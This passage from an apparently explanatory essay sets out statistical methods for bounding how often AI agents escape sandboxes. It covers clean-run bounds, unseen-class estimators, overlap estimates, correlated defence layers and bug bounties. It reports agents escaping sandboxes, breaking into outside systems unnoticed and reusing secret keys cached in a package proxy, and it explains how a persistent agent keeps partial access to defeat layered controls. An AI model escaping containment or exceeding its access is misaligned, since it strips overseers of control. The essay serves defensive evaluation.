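| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

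With these invented percentages, and treating attempts as independent, closing the known classes makes a large difference over 10 attempts and almost none over 1,000. Real attempts are not independent. But if the sandbox has no unlisted route that the agent can use, closing the known classes protects it however often the agent tries.

The defenders' reply is therefore strongest for an agent that bypasses the sandbox by accident, or that takes an easy shortcut when it finds one and otherwise gives up. It is weaker for an agent that persists and can discover new flaws, and such agents are becoming cheaper and more capable. Many attempts in the first round of SandboxEscapeBench cost about a dollar. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

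Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Safeguards in released models reduce the danger somewhat. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks in its tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But those tests cover users' requests for help with an attack, and an agent may leave its sandbox just to finish an ordinary task.

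An operator can also limit the number of attempts. If the developer's monitoring ends a session as soon as the agent tries to reach a forbidden file or address, a persistent agent may get only a few tries. Crashes can also alert the operator. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts on SandboxEscapeBench. Neither measure helps if the agent's first successful attempt looks like normal work, which may happen when every step of the bypass is permitted.

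## Estimating the failures that are not on the map

The map for build 12 cannot rule out failures that nobody has listed. The developer could settle for a limit on how often an unlisted failure will happen, or an estimate of how many kinds remain. Reliability engineers and ecologists have methods for both. These methods all rely on a record of past trials, and an agent that searches for a way out tends to violate their assumptions.

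### What a clean record allows

Suppose the developer watches *n* runs of the agent and sees no escape. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance *p* of an escape, the chance of seeing no escapes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the largest value for which this chance is at least 5%. That value is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is about e⁻³, or 5%, when *n* is large.

The bound is less reassuring when applied to future use. The chance of at least one escape in *n* further runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, by the formula for repeated attempts. The table applies the formula to 1,000 further runs, using invented test sizes.

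| Clean runs so far | Upper bound on *p* | Chance of an escape in the next 1,000 runs, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

The true rate may be well below the bound. But even if *p* is 0.1%, the sandbox would pass a 1,000-run test 37% of the time, and the next 1,000 runs would have a 63% chance of at least one escape. The 300,000 runs in the last row would cost about $50 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

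Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess instead of a bound. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a paper on automated software testing, states it as 1/(n + 2), or about 0.1% after 1,000 clean runs. The rule treats every value of *p* as equally likely before the tests begin. On that assumption, after any long series of clean runs, there is roughly an even chance of a failure before the number of runs doubles.

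Both calculations assume that *p* is the same in every run. If an agent repeats the same ten failed attacks in every run, 1,000 runs provide little more evidence than one. If agents learn from each other, as OpenAI's did through the package proxy, *p* rises over time. A new model or a larger budget also changes *p*. On SandboxEscapeBench, for example, success rates rose with the token limit. The developer's bound therefore applies only to the model, budget and kinds of task tested.

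A run also counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed an escape. If the developer's monitoring catches half of all escapes, the bound for 1,000 runs doubles to 0.6%. This is a practical concern because Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems without anyone noticing at the time.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli, who both worked at NASA, studied much stricter targets in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software that controls an aircraft might have to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

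One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

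An operator who confines a coding agent can usually accept a much higher failure rate than an aircraft designer can. Some tests also run far faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would need only about 16 days to check a system that receives one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. Fuzzers have the same advantage. According to Böhme, Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about 10 trillion test inputs a day.

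The developer could therefore test build 12's folder-sharing code with billions of strange requests. Testing the whole sandbox with an agent inside is much slower, because the agent needs minutes or hours to find something worth trying.

### CrowdStrike's clean record

*Secure Agent Harness Execution*, by the security company CrowdStrike, states that none of the agents the company uses to practise attacks has so far escaped its intended sandbox boundaries. It calls the testing extensive but gives no number of runs, attempts or hours, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the escape rate. The bound would be 3% for 100 comparable runs and 0.003% for 100,000.

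The runs may also not be comparable, because CrowdStrike chooses a configuration for each experiment and may leave some of its seven layers of protection inactive. A run with no failures under all seven layers is weak evidence about an experiment that used four.

The company has much of what a proper count would need. Its definition of escape is broad, covering leaked data, stolen credentials and excessive spending as well as access to the host. It also keeps an audit log that it says agents cannot modify. If it published the number of runs for each model and configuration, and said which agents were trying to escape, readers could work out how strongly its clean record suggests that the sandbox is secure.

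### Classes that nobody has seen

A different method estimates whether the next failure will belong to a class that is missing from the map. The Good-Turing estimate of that probability is

f₁/n,

where *n* is the number of recorded cases and f₁ is the number of classes with exactly one case. To see why this is reasonable, imagine removing each case in turn and checking whether its class still appears among the others. The class disappears only if it had a single case, which happens f₁ times in *n*.

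The Chao1 estimate gives the total number of classes:

S + f₁²/(2f₂),

where *S* is the number of classes seen so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If many classes have one case and few have two, the record has probably only begun to reach the rare classes.

Suppose an invented map has 60 cases in 12 classes, with four classes seen once and two seen twice. The estimated chance that the next case belongs to a new class is 4/60, or 6.7%. The estimated total is 12 + 16/4 = 16 classes, four more than the map contains.

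The total is best read as "at least 16". *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) explains that the statistician Anne Chao proposed the formula as a lower bound, because the unseen probability could be split among any number of rare classes. The missing 6.7% could be four classes with about 1.7% each or 4,000 classes with about 0.0017% each.

Both formulas treat the cases as independent draws from a population in which each class keeps the same probability. Cases on a failure-class map don't fit this assumption, because researchers look where they expect to find flaws and an agent tries whatever is still open. If the developer completely closes all 12 known classes, every bypass that still succeeds will belong to a new class, so the true figure will be 100%, not 6.7%. The estimate also applies only to the next recorded failure, so it doesn't show how likely a failure is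 in any given run.

The result also depends on how the map's makers define their classes. If they put the four single cases into one catch-all class, f₁ falls to zero, even though the sandbox hasn't changed. The estimated chance of a new class is then 0%, and the estimated total is nine classes, all already on the map. Ecologists have a similar difficulty with species. Böhme cites a study in which experts comparing two pictures of bumblebees correctly judged whether they showed the same species only 60% of the time.

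### How the estimates have fared in software testing

Böhme applied these formulas to fuzzing by treating each test input as an animal and the path it takes through the program as its species. An input that crashes the program in a new way counts as a new species, so the chance of finding any new species is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new crash.

In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image decoder. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which put the chance that the next input would take a new path at about 7 in a million. After a day, the chance was about 0.8 in a million. After a week, AFL had found no crashes and 5,392 paths, 99.7% of the estimated total of 5,408.

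Böhme notes that such claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, a survey of the world's rain forests that left out Madagascar would miss the species that live only there, however many animals the ecologists counted elsewhere. The seven findings by Cohen and colleagues cannot be used to estimate unseen flaws in hypervisors, because the team did not examine hypervisors.

AFL also uses earlier results to focus on inputs that reach new parts of the program, so the probabilities change during the test. Böhme's first experiments suggested that the estimates still worked reasonably well. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, later found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer adapts in this way. An engineer who relied on them might stop a test that needed to run orders of magnitude longer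 to reach the intended level of risk. The paper introduces estimators that account for adaptation.

Liyanage and colleagues looked at week-long tests of 32 programs by 11 fuzzers. For 31 of the programs, the amount of code reached showed no sign of levelling off when plotted against the logarithm of time. One of the 31 was the image program from Böhme's example, although the two studies measured progress differently. The researchers also compared seven estimators on programs whose true limit was unknown, and all seven predicted a limit that the fuzzers could exceed.

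The estimates can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test enters a long, rarely used part of a program. The number of code sections seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the Good-Turing estimate becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their correction instead counts the tests that contain at least one such section. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. A mapmaker could use the same correction, since one large incident can add several classes to a map at once.

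Some researchers propose waiting to make an estimate until the number of classes seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, when a fuzzer's adaptation should no longer matter much. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this rule. It points out that the effect of adaptation might shrink, level off or grow again during a fuzzing run.

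Even without adaptation, forecasts have a limited range. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, proved that a forecaster with *n* samples can predict the number of new species in a further sample only if its size is at most proportional to *n* log *n*. For a map with 60 cases, that limit is probably a few hundred more cases. To go further, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) assumes that the frequencies of rare species follow a power law, which nobody has shown for sandbox failures.

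*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant method for AI agents. A developer runs an agent on one task after another, and the method updates an upper bound on the chance that the next task will produce a new kind of failure. The developer can check the bound after every task and stop as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary 95% bound used this way would be wrong more than 5% of the time.

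Li and colleagues let the developer define a new failure as one that existing defences would not address, which suits a failure-class map. On records of real coding agents, their bound was tighter than the Good-Turing bounds they compared it with. The basic method needs test tasks from the same fixed distribution as the tasks in actual use, and an extension handles known differences between the two distributions. For build 12, the method could bound accidental failures during ordinary programming, but not the success of an agent that tries to bypass the sandbox, or of next month's model.

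### Overlap between two teams

Ecologists also estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have used the method to estimate the number of faults in large programs. With finds of n₁ and n₂, of which *m* are the same, the estimated total is

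n₁n₂/m.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in build 12 and another finds 15, with 6 flaws on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20 flaws, or 30%. If its 15 flaws are also 30% of all the flaws, the total is 50. Together the teams have found 29, so 21 remain to be found.

The calculation works only if a flaw that one team finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the other team. Teams that use the same scanner or the same AI model will not meet this condition. Suppose build 12 has 200 flaws, but the scanner that both teams use can detect only 50 of them. The teams could easily get the results above, and their estimate of 50 would leave out the 150 flaws that the scanner can't detect. If the teams divide the work, their estimate will be too high instead. For example, if one examines the shared folder and the other the network, they might find only one flaw in common,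 and the estimate would be 300.

The estimate also depends on recognising when two teams have found the same flaw. For example, one team might report the Cowork escape as a kernel flaw and another as excessive sharing. Someone comparing their lists would then miss the match and overestimate the total number of flaws.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes another option, planting flaws to see how many the testers find. If they find 8 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones, the estimate is 12/0.8 = 15 real flaws in total. But somebody had to think of the planted flaws, so testers may find them more easily than flaws that nobody has thought of.

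### Layers that fail together

Operators often rely on several layers because the chance that all of them fail seems tiny. As a hypothetical example, if two controls each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. But if a flaw in a kernel they share disables both 0.2% of the time, the chance that both fail is at least 0.2%, or 20 times as high. Adding a third control that the same flaw disables would not bring the chance that all of them fail below 0.2%.

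In general, for failures *A* and *B*,

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)].

The term in brackets is zero if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli show why testing cannot establish that the term is small enough. If two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a test lasting 100 years would still probably show no joint failure.

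Components built by people working separately can still fail together. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers produced 27 versions of the same program. The researchers ran each version on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Sandbox layers do different jobs, so they may have less in common than these programs did, but they often share an operator, a kernel and a set of permitted exceptions.

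CrowdStrike describes its seven layers as independent. The firewall and the virtual machine seem to use separate mechanisms, but the containers and the process sandbox appear to depend on the same kernel inside the virtual machine, so one kernel flaw could defeat both. CrowdStrike acknowledges that a kernel exploit could defeat its process sandbox, and relies on the containers and the virtual machine to contain the damage. If the kernel is shared, the virtual machine would probably provide most of that containment. The layers also have to let the agent reach certain services, and OpenAI's package proxy was an exception of that kind.

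A persistent agent makes dependence worse because it can keep what it gains. Suppose it makes 100 attempts, and each has a 1% chance of defeating any given control. If it must defeat two controls in the same attempt, its overall chance is about 1%. If it can defeat one control, keep that access and use later attempts on the other, its chance rises to about 26%. OpenAI's agents kept access this way when they reused secret keys that earlier agents had stored in the proxy's cache. Resetting the sandbox and replacing its credentials after each session would remove much of this advantage.

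### What a bug bounty adds

A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, can bring in people whose methods differ from those of the operator's own testers. That makes an overlap estimate more believable. Duplicate reports also help with that estimate. At the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, several attacks on coding agents used flaws that the vendors already knew about. Perhaps few flaws of that kind were left, or the contestants used much the same tools as the people who had already reported those flaws.

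If nobody claims a bounty, the sandbox may be strong, or the prize may be too small to justify the search. In a hypothetical case, a researcher expects to spend $200,000 on a search with a 10% chance of winning $1 million. The expected prize is $100,000, so the researcher is better off not trying, even if the sandbox has several bypasses. Someone who already has a bypass may also prefer to sell it elsewhere or keep it. If AI agents cut the cost of the same search to $20,000, more people would try, and another month without a claim would be stronger evidence that the sandbox is secure.

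As with CrowdStrike's record, outsiders who see an unclaimed prize do not know how many people tried to win it, for how long or against which version. Vercel's two-week programme could support a numerical bound only if the company published those details. Even then, the bound would apply only to the people who chose to take part and the attacks the rules allowed.

Bounties can also reduce the number of flaws, but by how much is disputed. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) quotes the security writer Dan Geer's view that vulnerabilities are scarce enough for a single buyer to corner the market. Spring argues that the supply is practically unlimited and recommends fast patching and resilient systems instead. That argument rests heavily on undecidability, which does not show that any particular program still has a flaw. Spring's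 advice is sensible for the host kernel in build 12, which is huge and changes constantly. The package proxy only returns files from a fixed collection, so a few rounds of bounties might well find every flaw in it, but the developer could not conclude from a lack of further reports that none remained.
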